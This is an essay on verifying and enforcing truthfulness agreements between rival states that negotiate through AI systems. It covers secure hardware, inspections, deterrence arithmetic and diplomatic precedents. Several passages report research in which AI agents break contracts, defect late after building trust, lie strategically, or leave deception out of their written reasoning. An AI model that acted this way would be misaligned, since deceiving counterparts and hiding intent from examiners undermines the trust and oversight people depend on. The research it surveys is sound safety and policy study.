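Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed way to address distrust of chips. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, monitors the data going in and out, and can block computations that break an agreed rule. An enclosure would detect tampering and disable the chip. The design would be public, and a group of authorised parties would have to approve any change to the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

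Under a truthfulness agreement, the secure processor would check that the chip was running the certified model with the certified instructions, then sign and number the answer. It wouldn't have to judge whether the answer was true, and its task would be simpler than recognising a forbidden training run. Letting the processor withhold a signature would be safer than letting it shut the system down, because a rival that found a flaw could use the shutdown power to silence the other side's negotiator during a crisis.

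*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways rivals could come to trust such a device. They could examine an existing design, but they might miss a subtle weakness, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards. They could design a new device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own secure processor, and the device would lock if the two processors produced different results. Each government would then have to trust only its own processor and the component that compared the results, which might sit inside several enclosures made by different countries.

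Physical protection is probably the weakest part. Aarne and Petrie note that experts can verify software and the logic of a chip more rigorously than a tamper-proof box. They also suggest taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and one might be enough to run a lying negotiator. Rivals could instead make 20 devices, let the examiners choose 18 to take apart, and use the remaining two. If one of the 20 were compromised, the examiners would have a 90 percent chance of opening it. They could still overlook the flaw, and someone could tamper with the remaining two later.

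### What an examiner could learn

Even with better hardware, inspections can reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the access needed to show compliance can also help a rival attack. The paper models a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. The rival needs enough access to catch cheating reliably, but if it learns too much, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. When the least access that would catch cheating is more than the most the monitored state can safely give, the two states can't agree on inspections, even though both would gain from limiting arms.

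They use this to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

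This history shows how hard it would have been to establish that an Iraqi AI system's denials were trustworthy. The system would have needed the security office's records to determine that no weapons programme existed. Foreign examiners would have had to question it to test whether it reported those records truthfully, and it would also have held information on how to reach Saddam.

A foreign examiner could use a military AI adviser as an intelligence source, and a more truthful adviser would be a better source. If the roughly 3,000 questions needed to catch a system that rarely lies concerned real forces, truthful answers would describe the army in detail. The examiner could use invented records instead, but the system might recognise the test. Letting the system decline sensitive questions would protect the secrets but leave the examiner with fewer answers in which to catch a lie.

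Even if the model holds no military secrets, examiners who took a copy home could rehearse the coming negotiation thousands of times and learn what terms it would accept. They should therefore test it on a machine that the other side controls or that both sides guard, and leave with only the results.

The danger is much smaller when examiners check only which software is running. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time and settled on more limited ones. These included a sensor at a production site that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. Fujimoto and Benz are right that AI has no comparable measurement for harmful behaviour. A hash comes close for the narrower question of whether two pieces of software are the same, since the rival learns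 little more than whether they match.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even narrow information accumulates. Repeated reports on a laboratory's computing might reveal the pace of its experiments, and a rival can store them until it has better AI to analyse them. The numbers on a negotiator's signed answers might show when a government was preparing an offer. Daley expects states that fear such leaks to release less. That would leave more doubt about compliance and lead domestic opponents to demand more access. In early 1963, for example, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

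### Ways to reveal less

A government could keep its military adviser away from foreigners and negotiate through a separate system that holds few secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous when few other secrets are stored with what is being inspected. The ministry would brief the negotiator only on the subjects listed in the agreement, so examiners could question it quite freely. But they would learn only that it reports its briefing faithfully. They would learn little about what the government really knows, because a government that wanted to lie would put the lie in the briefing.

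The rivals could also run the negotiating system on a computer they guard together. Baker and colleagues describe such an arrangement for testing AI models. The verifier supplies and secures the chips, while the other side controls the room, watches the operators and limits what leaves. The room might need shielding against radio signals. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* recommends research on the similar problem of showing two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. Guards from both sides would make it hard to swap the system unnoticed. But no defence ministry would load its war plans onto a computer supplied by its rival, so this arrangement also suits a negotiator with few secrets.

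A confidential AI auditor could in principle examine a state's secrets without revealing them. In Forethought's design, two parties agree on an AI auditor and a list of questions. The auditor reads one party's confidential data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It reports to both parties what it concluded and how adequate it found its access, and its operators then delete the data. Such an auditor could compare a negotiator's briefing with the original military and cabinet records, which a check on the software can't do.

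Both governments would have to verify which model the AI inspector was and that it couldn't send the data elsewhere. The inspector would also have to recognise forged records, even if a state had fabricated a whole archive. Forethought considers the most useful versions of such an inspector technologically difficult, and suggests starting with a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one.

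Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the rival chooses the questions. Twelve answers can identify one hiding place among 4,096 (2¹²). The governments should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them. A human third party would face similar difficulties. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral monitor could avoid the trade-off they describe in principle, but a state may doubt that the monitor is impartial or free of the rival's spies.

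Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. A ministry could use one to prove that the certified model had produced an answer from a particular sealed briefing, without showing the model or the briefing. The rival wouldn't have to trust the ministry's chips, because the proof depends on mathematics, but the proof wouldn't show that the briefing was true. Ansari reports working demonstrations for small models, but the extra computing needed for the leading ones is orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. A ministry that sends a few hundred important messages might accept that much computing when a company could not, as long as each proof finished in time to be useful.

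Finally, a rival could check statements afterwards against satellite images, intercepted messages and opened archives, without access to the speaker's systems. The naval treaties between the world wars worked in much the same way. They had no provision for inspections, but they limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. Each marked statement that later proves accurate would be some evidence that the next one is accurate too, provided the speaker couldn't predict which statements the rival would be able to check. But much of this evidence would arrive after the crisis, and some of it would be too sensitive for the rival to publish.

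### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it detects | What it reveals | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested and signed statements | A different model or changed instructions | Whether the software matches, and when the system was active | Chips that both rivals trust |
| Sealed logs that examiners re-run | A different model, and false briefings if examiners also see the original records | The briefing, to whoever re-runs the log | A secure place to re-run logs, and access to the original records |
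| Zero-knowledge proofs | A different model | Very little beyond the answer | Proofs that are affordable for large models |
| A jointly guarded server | A swapped system or physical tampering | Possibly the briefing, if a rival's parts leak it | Proven ways to vet the machine |
| A confidential AI inspector | False briefings and misleading statements | The agreed answers, if the inspector is secure | An inspector that both sides trust and that can recognise forged records |
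| Outside evidence | False statements about observable facts | Nothing new about the speaker, but possibly the accuser's sources | Timely evidence about intentions |

Two governments that wanted to begin soon could combine a sealed server, signed and numbered statements, and hashed logs, and use their own intelligence services to check what they could. Switching to a lying system would then require breaking the seals, extracting a key or finding a flaw in the chip, which a capable state might still manage. It would be easier to give the certified system a false briefing, which only outside evidence or someone with access to the original records could expose.

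## Calculating what cheating pays and how to deter it

If the examiners did not detect a false briefing, the government behind it could stay in the agreement, lie through its AI system and be believed. The earlier example of two states bargaining over a prize worth 100 gives a rough estimate of how much a government would gain from this cheating and how likely discovery would have to be to deter it.

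### What a believed lie is worth

As a receiver, the cheat always says that it is resolute. The demander believes it and offers 40, which the cheat accepts whether or not the claim was true. As a demander, the cheat faces a truthful rival and averages 70. Its overall average is (70 + 40) / 2 = 55 per crisis. Its victim averages 45, getting 60 as a demander, because it now makes the safe offer every time, and 30 as a truthful receiver.

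| What a state does while its rival is truthful | Its average | Its rival's average | Crises ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the agreement | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Openly refuses to join | 52 | 46 | 10% |
| Cheats covertly | 55 | 45 | 0% |

Covert cheating beats open refusal because of the type 1 crises, in which the receiver is probably irresolute. In these crises, the demander ignores a claim of resolve from a state outside the agreement and offers 20, but offers 40 if a member makes the same claim. Lying therefore becomes more valuable as the two sides' trust in the agreement grows.

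Nobody goes to war while the cheating lasts, since the victim keeps making offers that every receiver accepts. Once the victim discovers the cheating, the states stop believing each other, demanders go back to gambling, and a fifth of crises end in war again.

### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose that discovery ends the agreement for good and returns both states to a payoff of 48. Let *d* be the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in any one crisis, and let *k* be the discount factor, or how much the next crisis counts compared with the present one. If *k* is 0.9, a payoff of 50 in the next crisis is worth 45 today.

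Cheating in one crisis gains 5. Discovery costs 2 in every later crisis, and those losses add up to:

2*k* + 2*k*² + 2*k*³ + … = 2*k* / (1 − *k*)

The threat of discovery deters cheating if this sum, multiplied by *d*, is at least 5. In other words:

2*kd* ≥ 5(1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.9, the state stands to lose 18, so *d* must be at least 5/18, or about 28 percent. When *k* is 0.8, it stands to lose only 8, so *d* must be at least 5/8, or about 63 percent. If *k* is below 5/7, or about 0.71, the loss is smaller than 5, and the state will cheat even if it is sure to be caught.

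A right to silence reduces the temptation to cheat. If demanders don't treat silence as weakness in type 2 crises, an irresolute receiver already gets 40 there without lying. Cheating then yields 53, a gain of 3 instead of 5, and the chance of discovery needed to deter it at *k* = 0.9 drops to about 17 percent.

These figures depend on when the government decides to cheat. The gain of 5 is an average over all crises, so it applies to a government that installs a lying system in advance, without knowing whether it will need one. A state is an irresolute receiver in only a quarter of its crises, and in those the lie is worth 20. A government that can wait until it is in that position will compare a gain of 20 with a future loss of 18, and it will lie even if discovery is certain.

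There is a strong argument for verification that makes late changes difficult. If replacing a sealed server takes months, a government has to decide whether to cheat before a crisis, when the expected gain is small. But officials can write a false briefing in an afternoon, so a government could still cheat that way during the crisis, and the threat of losing the agreement may not deter it.

### False alarms and penalties

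An innocent state can also lose the agreement if its rival wrongly concludes that it lied. Let *d* now be the total chance that the agreement ends after a crisis in which a state cheats, and suppose the chance is 5 percent after one in which it complies. (To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody accuses its rival.)

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. The agreement may end soon anyway, so at *k* = 0.9 the future that a cheat puts at risk shrinks from 18 to 1.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 12.4. And cheating raises the chance of losing it from 5 percent instead of from zero. Deterrence therefore requires:

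(*d* − 0.05) × 12.4 ≥ 5

This raises *d* from 28 percent to about 45 percent. If false alarms ended the agreement after more than about 21 percent of crises, no detection rate would be high enough.

Adding a separate penalty lowers the *d* needed to deter cheating. Suppose a state also loses 10, a tenth of the prize, whenever a panel finds that it lied. An innocent state now loses an average of 0.5 per crisis to false alarms, which cuts the value of its future in the agreement to 9.3. But a state that cheats risks losing both that future and the penalty, 19.3 in all, so *d* only has to be about 31 percent.

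| Discount factor *k* | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 5% false alarms and a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 45% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 80% | 38% |
| 0.7 | Impossible | Impossible | 43% |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 49% |

The penalty helps most when states care little about the future, because it takes effect at once. A penalty of 40 would be too large, because false alarms would reduce an innocent state's payoff by an average of 2 per crisis. That is everything the state gains from the agreement, so no state would sign.

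Another remedy is to act only when two independent checks both find cheating. Suppose each check catches 60 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent states. Both checks would then accuse 36 percent of cheats but only 0.25 percent of innocent states. At that rate of false alarms, *d* has to be about 29 percent to deter cheating without a penalty, and the pair's 36 percent is above that. An agreement between two honest states would last 400 crises on average instead of 20. However, two checks that rely on the same satellite photographs would not be independent and would often make the same mistake.

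In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to punish liars on weak evidence in a simulated online market. Language models wrote product listings for competing sellers, and the platform saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. Penalties that treated every complaint as true, or averaged complaints over time, cost honest sellers between 4 and 11 percent of their sales. A penalty that ignored complaints up to a level slightly above the normal rate of mistakes cost honest sellers nothing and gave buyers and honest sellers a better combined outcome. A careful liar could still make some false claims without exceeding that level.

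Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers check trusted sellers less. With their numbers, a buyer misled by the most trusted seller is about 4.6 times less likely to complain than one misled by the least trusted, so their penalty increases with the seller's reputation. States could also relax their checks. After ten years without a known lie, a rival may move its analysts to other work, which would lower *d* when lies are most believable.

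### What the discount factor means for states

A government's *k* depends on its patience and on whether there will be another crisis in which the agreement matters. Suppose two rivals have a serious crisis every four years, and their governments value each year 5 percent less than the one before. Then *k* is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and *d* must be about 57 percent even without false alarms. If there is also a one in five chance that the agreement will be worthless by the next crisis, *k* falls to 0.65, and the threat of losing the agreement is no longer enough to deter cheating.

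A one in five chance does not seem high to me. A leader close to retirement may not care what happens in four years, and a successor may abandon the agreement for unrelated reasons. Rapid progress in AI could also make today's tests and seals useless, or give one side such a large lead that it never needs to bargain with the other again.

The stakes also vary between crises. If one crisis matters three times as much as usual, cheating in it gains 15 on average, while the future loss is still 18 at *k* = 0.9. The required *d* then rises from 28 to 83 percent. If the crisis matters more than 3.6 times as much as usual, only a separate penalty can deter cheating. A state might therefore tell the truth through a long series of fishing disputes and lie in the first crisis over who will control superintelligence.

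### DeepMind's experiments with broken agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind tested several ways of punishing AI agents that broke their word in the seven-player board game Diplomacy (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). Before each turn, the agents offered each other contracts about the coming moves. In some games a contract was a promise not to attack, and in others it specified an exact set of moves. The agents were not language models and did not converse. Agents that could make contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

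At first every agent had to keep its contracts. When the researchers removed this restriction, some agents began to choose whichever move was best for them if the other side kept its word. These cheats won two to three times as often as agents that always honoured their contracts.

The researchers then gave the honest agents two possible responses. Some refused, for the rest of the game, all contracts with a player that had broken one with them. This greatly reduced the advantage of cheating and in some line-ups reversed it. Others punished the offender, giving as much weight to lowering its chance of winning as to improving their own. When punishers were in the majority, cheats won much less often than punishers did.

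A more patient cheat did slightly better. Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to choose when to start breaking contracts in games against six punishers. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept at least 99.7 percent of its contracts and won between 1 and 1.7 percent more often than the punishers. In the games where it broke a promise of peace, it first did so on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53 percent of them, a very good result with seven players.

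In the worked example's terms, this agent cheated when *k* was low, because the game was nearly over and it had little left to lose. A treaty examiner who had watched the agent for 80 turns would probably have certified it as honest.

Punishment was also easier in the game than it would be between states. Every player could see every move, so players discovered each broken contract at once and never accused anyone falsely. A player that broke several contracts could face several punishers, whereas a state that breaks a two-state agreement has only one victim to punish it. But punishing set the punisher back enough that Kramár and colleagues thought agents free to learn might gradually give it up. DeepMind suggested that repeated games or a reputation system might be needed to prevent this.

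### Punishment among language-model agents

Later experiments with language models confirm that AI agents often break their promises when there is no penalty for doing so. Leading models broke public promises in 56.6 percent of the one-off games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026). In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played the full game of Diplomacy with free conversation and broke, on average, between 35 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises.

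Models also cheat near the end of a deal, as the tuned Diplomacy agent did. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had three recent models carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks with partners that kept to the terms. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. But breaches became much rarer when the researchers told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, or told them not to break the contract first.

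*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. On a scale where 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates, six models scored 0.07 in one-off games. They scored 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. When partners changed and players could only look up each other's record, they scored 0.32 at best. With contracts that enforced payments between players, they scored 0.80.

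Cooperation is probably harder to sustain under a truthfulness agreement than in the repeated games. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheater gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round, so a *k* of one half is enough to sustain cooperation. In the worked example, a state that lies gains 5 and loses 2 in each later crisis, so *k* must be higher.

Language models have been poor at punishing each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let groups of seven agents contribute to a common fund and choose whether to join an institution whose members could reward or fine each other. Llama 3.3 joined almost every time and contributed nearly 19 of its 20 tokens, but it gave far more rewards than fines, whereas people in the original human experiment gave more fines than rewards. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, joined only 28 percent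 of the time and contributed about 5 tokens.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), traders could give up 1 unit of their own welfare to destroy 3 units of a cheater's. Honest traders ended up with 685 units on average, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk and 1,556 when a neutral mediator could carry out trades for them. Ng and Shen think the agents left punishment to others to avoid losing welfare themselves. They ran each condition only once, so the exact ranking may not hold. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no connection with the punishment it gave in the next, so the agents didn't seem to retaliate.

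Automatic penalties from a central authority have worked better. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models ran competing firms that could divide a market between them. A program monitored them for collusion and responded first with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Over 90 runs it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. About half the runs without this program reached the worst level of collusion, while about half the runs with it stayed at the lowest level. Two rival states have no such authority above them, but they could agree in advance on a fixed scale of responses.

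Punishing an AI system may also achieve nothing if someone else decides how it behaves. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of Grok agents in which victims could report crimes. In one study, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one hour of game time, but 54 of the 57 punishments went to a single agent whose instructions encouraged it to offend. In four of five pairs of runs, there was less crime when victims could prove their reports from a signed record of every action, which suggests that other agents may have responded to the risk of being caught. The researchers designed the record system themselves.

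A diplomatic AI system that lies on its government's instructions resembles the agent with 54 punishments. Suspending the system or lowering its trust score would do little, because the government could replace it. The penalty has to fall on the officials who decide what the system says.

### Telling a lie from an error

A rule against negligent falsehoods doesn't require proof of intent, but the right response to a violation may still depend on intent. For example, a government that lied to win an island should face a larger penalty than one whose clerk misread a table.

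The system's own records might help show which it was. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write a private plan, announce a move and then choose one. In the games with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the moves that contradicted an announcement were already in the private plan. But in a game where everyone lost unless one player volunteered to make a sacrifice, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's contradictory moves were planned this way. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that when models broke their promises, their written reasoning usually didn't show that they knew it. A plan to deceive is therefore good evidence of guilt, but its absence from the log proves little. Governments that expected inspectors to read the logs would also make sure their systems wrote nothing incriminating.

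Adjudicators could also look at whom the errors helped. Honest mistakes about troop numbers should sometimes make a state look stronger and sometimes weaker. If each is equally likely, the chance that eight honest mistakes all help the speaker is 1 in 256. Most crises would not produce eight proven mistakes, so this test would be more useful for routine exchanges.

A lighter penalty for errors that a government corrects itself would encourage early corrections. But a full amnesty would let a government lie during a crisis, accept the better settlement and apologise afterwards. It should at least have to give back what it gained from the falsehood, which is 20 in the example. A deliberate lie would need a larger penalty. If the rival discovers only half of such lies, the penalty would have to be about 40, including any loss from the agreement ending, to cancel the expected gain.

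False accusations can be deliberate too. In another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, one organisation both ran the town's records and had agents living there. When it cheated, it upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. A government that wanted to leave an agreement without being blamed would also have a motive to invent a violation, which is another reason to leave verdicts to a joint panel.

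### Who could punish a great power

The victim can always end the agreement, but then it and the cheat each lose 2 per crisis, so after a few months both would gain by restarting it. A government that expects this will not fear the threat much. At *k* = 0.9, if the agreement is suspended for three crises, the cheat loses about 4.9, slightly less than it gained by lying, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

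It would be better if the victim gained by carrying out the punishment. For example, the offender's systems could remain bound by the rule for the next three crises while the victim's were free to bluff. The offender would average 46 and the victim 52. The offender would lose about 9.8 in all, so a 51 percent chance of discovery would deter cheating if a second offence ended the agreement. The offender would have a reason to accept these terms, because its average would return to 50 afterwards, whereas leaving the agreement would keep it at 48 permanently. Examiners would first have to certify its systems again, because nobody would believe them otherwise.

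Ending the agreement does not punish a state that would rather be without it, such as one that is nearly always the receiver. If its rival has been paying it to stay in, the rival can punish it by stopping the payments.

Something similar may have happened with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By 2007, Vladimir Putin was complaining that it no longer served Russia's interests. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed Russia from limits it had wanted to escape.

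Outside powers can sometimes impose larger penalties. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of its central bank's reserves. The war continued, and other governments now have a reason to keep their money where rivals can't reach it. A member of the UN Security Council with a veto can block any penalty the Council proposes against it. Two states could instead each deposit money in advance with a country they both trust, and forfeit it if the panel ruled against them. This would deter lying only if the deposits were large compared with what a state could gain by lying, which in a territorial dispute might mean many billions of dollars.

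Governments have usually responded to arms-control violations slowly and often weakly. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme brought no formal penalty, even after Boris Yeltsin admitted it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, more than seven years after Syria submitted an incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT II limits, but the two countries kept arguing about the Soviet encryption of missile-test telemetry until the START treaty.

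The Krasnoyarsk radar is a more hopeful case. The United States stayed in the treaty on missile defences after it discovered the violation. In 1988 it said it could not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar existed, and the Soviet government, which wanted such an agreement, gave way the next year. Mikhail Gorbachev was also trying to improve relations with the West, so the American threat may not have been decisive. Still, it allowed the United States to withhold something Moscow wanted without giving up a treaty Washington still found useful. But the result came six years after the discovery, and a state that lies to win a crisis may need to be believed for only a few days.

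## Negotiating the agreement or a substitute for it

A state that nearly always has to answer its rival's demands would lose by joining a truthfulness agreement, even if nobody cheated. In the worked example, it loses 4 per crisis and the state making the demands gains 8, so both would be better off with the agreement if the demanding state paid the other between 4 and 8 per crisis. A payment of 6 would divide the net gain equally.

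### Paying the state that loses

The payment could take many forms. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their deals included better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A truthfulness agreement could be included in a similar package. Leaders would find this easier to defend at home than paying a rival directly to be truthful.

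A fixed yearly sum is better than a payment for each crisis, which would give the receiver a reason to welcome crises. If the two states have a serious crisis every four years, a payment of 6 per crisis becomes 1.5 a year.

How much compensation the receiver needs depends on how often demanders gamble. If they gamble in 90 percent of crises, the receiver loses only 0.8 on average from truthfulness, which leaves ample room for a deal. If they gamble in 10 percent, it loses 7.2, and the demander still gains only 8. A receiver would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its loss, and the two governments would have to agree on the compensation while both could still bluff.

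The demander could instead offer a right to silence. As long as it keeps making the safe offer to silent receivers in type 2 crises, both sides do exactly as well as if it had paid 4. But while a receiver can see whether a payment has arrived, it can't be sure in advance how its rival will interpret silence.

### Signing before the next crisis

Suppose a demander proposes the agreement in the middle of a type 2 crisis, and the receiver is irresolute. Without the proposal, the receiver could expect an offer of 40. If it signs and its AI system has to answer, it gets 20. It would also gain 2 in each later crisis, but with a discount factor of 0.9 those gains are worth 18 today, less than the 20 it loses now. A resolute receiver loses nothing by signing, so a refusal suggests that the receiver is irresolute, and the demander will offer 20. The proposal therefore leaves an irresolute receiver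 with 20 less in this crisis whether it signs or not.

If the agreement takes effect only after the present crisis, both kinds of receiver gain 18 by signing, so signing reveals nothing about the current dispute. This assumes that a state's resolve in one crisis doesn't predict its resolve in the next. But a government that fears war this year will probably fear it next year too, so a delay of several years would be safer.

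Eagerness to sign is harder to interpret. A government may be tired of having its warnings ignored, or it may think it can cheat without being caught, which in the example yields 5 more per crisis than honest membership. Its rival could test this by proposing stricter inspections. A government that wants to be believed has a reason to accept them, although it may still refuse those that would expose military secrets.

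### From accidents to resolve

States that don't trust each other often begin with confidence-building measures, small steps that make their behaviour more predictable, such as hotlines and notice of troop movements. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop whose participants listed such measures for AI, including crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, and joint exercises to find a system's faults. These measures are often voluntary and easy to change, and they can grow into formal rules.

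A truthfulness agreement could grow in the same way:

| Subject | What the systems would report | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Accidental launches, AI systems that exceeded their orders, troop movements | Reports that embarrassed the sender and proved true |
| Capability | Results of agreed tests, whether a weapons programme has stopped | Inspections that withstood attempts to defeat them, and rulings that each side accepted when it lost |
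| Resolve | Decisions already taken, the probability of fighting | |

Incidents are a good place to start because a government that has made a mistake usually wants its rival to know that it was a mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis system first identified the plane as a military aircraft, then correctly as a civilian one, but the crew relied on the first reading. A trusted AI system with access to the ship's records could have explained this to Iran quickly. Iran would still have had good reason to be furious, but might have been less inclined to think the attack was deliberate.

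The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, a question the workshop left open. They would also need to answer each other's hotline calls. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher's possible explanation was that Chinese officers avoid being the person who reports a problem to their superiors. An AI system wouldn't have that reason to avoid a call, but its government could still order it not to answer.

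A long run of harmless reports wouldn't justify moving on to capability, because a government that planned to lie in a serious crisis would send them too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a state will keep to the rule when the truth hurts. The state's system then volunteers that it launched a missile by mistake. A state that keeps to the rule might admit this half the time, since it may also stay silent, while an opportunist might admit it one time in ten. The chance that the state can be trusted rises to:

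(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 92 percent

Reports on capability would need more checking. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders have trouble verifying these cards, and that adversaries may have reason to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Two states could instead run the same tests together, on machines they both guard.

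*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about AI that can match people at most tasks, contains differing views on how urgent this is. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how far their rivals have got. Mueller adds that a government might attack because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is close to a decisive weapon. Both arguments support reporting on capability, at least when the truth is less frightening than the rumour. But Brundage thinks the speed of the race is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety, and accurate reports might not slow it down.

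Dealing with resolve before capability would usually give away fewer military secrets. I would still leave resolve until last, because lies about it are the hardest to catch. As a compromise, the two sides could extend the agreement to a few decisions that leave records, such as an order to call up reservists, while they were still working on capability.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

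The United States and China have already announced something close to the first step. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced the same things but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The difference is harmless in an announcement, but if it were carried into a rule about false statements, one side could argue that an accident with an ordinary targeting program was not an SI incident.

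Before the summit, US and Chinese economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

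Neither government appears to have promised that its reports through the incident channel will be true. Adding that promise would be a modest change, since governments already have some interest in explaining accidents honestly. The two governments could first apply it to written reports from officials, then extend it to AI systems if these started to draft or send the reports.

The leaders' public positions leave some room for a rule about diplomatic statements. At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such a rule would not limit how capable either side's AI became, and officials could approve each statement before it went out. Trump might still object to outside inspections or penalties.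 The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by November, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place.

A broader treaty seems further off. Shoker and colleagues point out that the United Nations talks on conventional weapons focus on obvious weapons, which leaves out most AI that could influence a diplomatic crisis. Vaynman and Volpe, in their paper in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubt that ordinary arms control suits AI. Civilian and military AI are often the same product, so inspectors would have to examine both a state's military secrets and its economic ones.

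Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones, for example by using different hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. A truthfulness agreement could use the same approach on a smaller scale, because it only has to distinguish certified diplomatic systems from all others. It would also need the companies' cooperation, since a government that uses a commercial model to negotiate can't easily open it to examiners without the developer's help.

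Two rivals would probably find it easiest to begin with an agreement between themselves. But Shoker and colleagues note that when there are three major military powers, one may try to exploit crisis communications between the other two. If an American system truthfully told China that Washington would not fight over a particular island, Russia would want that information too.

### Revealing a secret only to a state that has bound itself

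A ban on lying does little for a state whose strength depends on a secret, because the state will keep quiet. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a procedure that could help. In the paper's example, one country offers another a share of some territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point.

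Suppose that hitting the weak point gains the first country 10 and hitting the wrong place loses it 15. It won't attack on a guess, because with even odds it would lose 2.5 on average. After an inspection, it would know where to strike and would gain 10, so a strong country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the other is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer, and a strong country fights rather than accept it.

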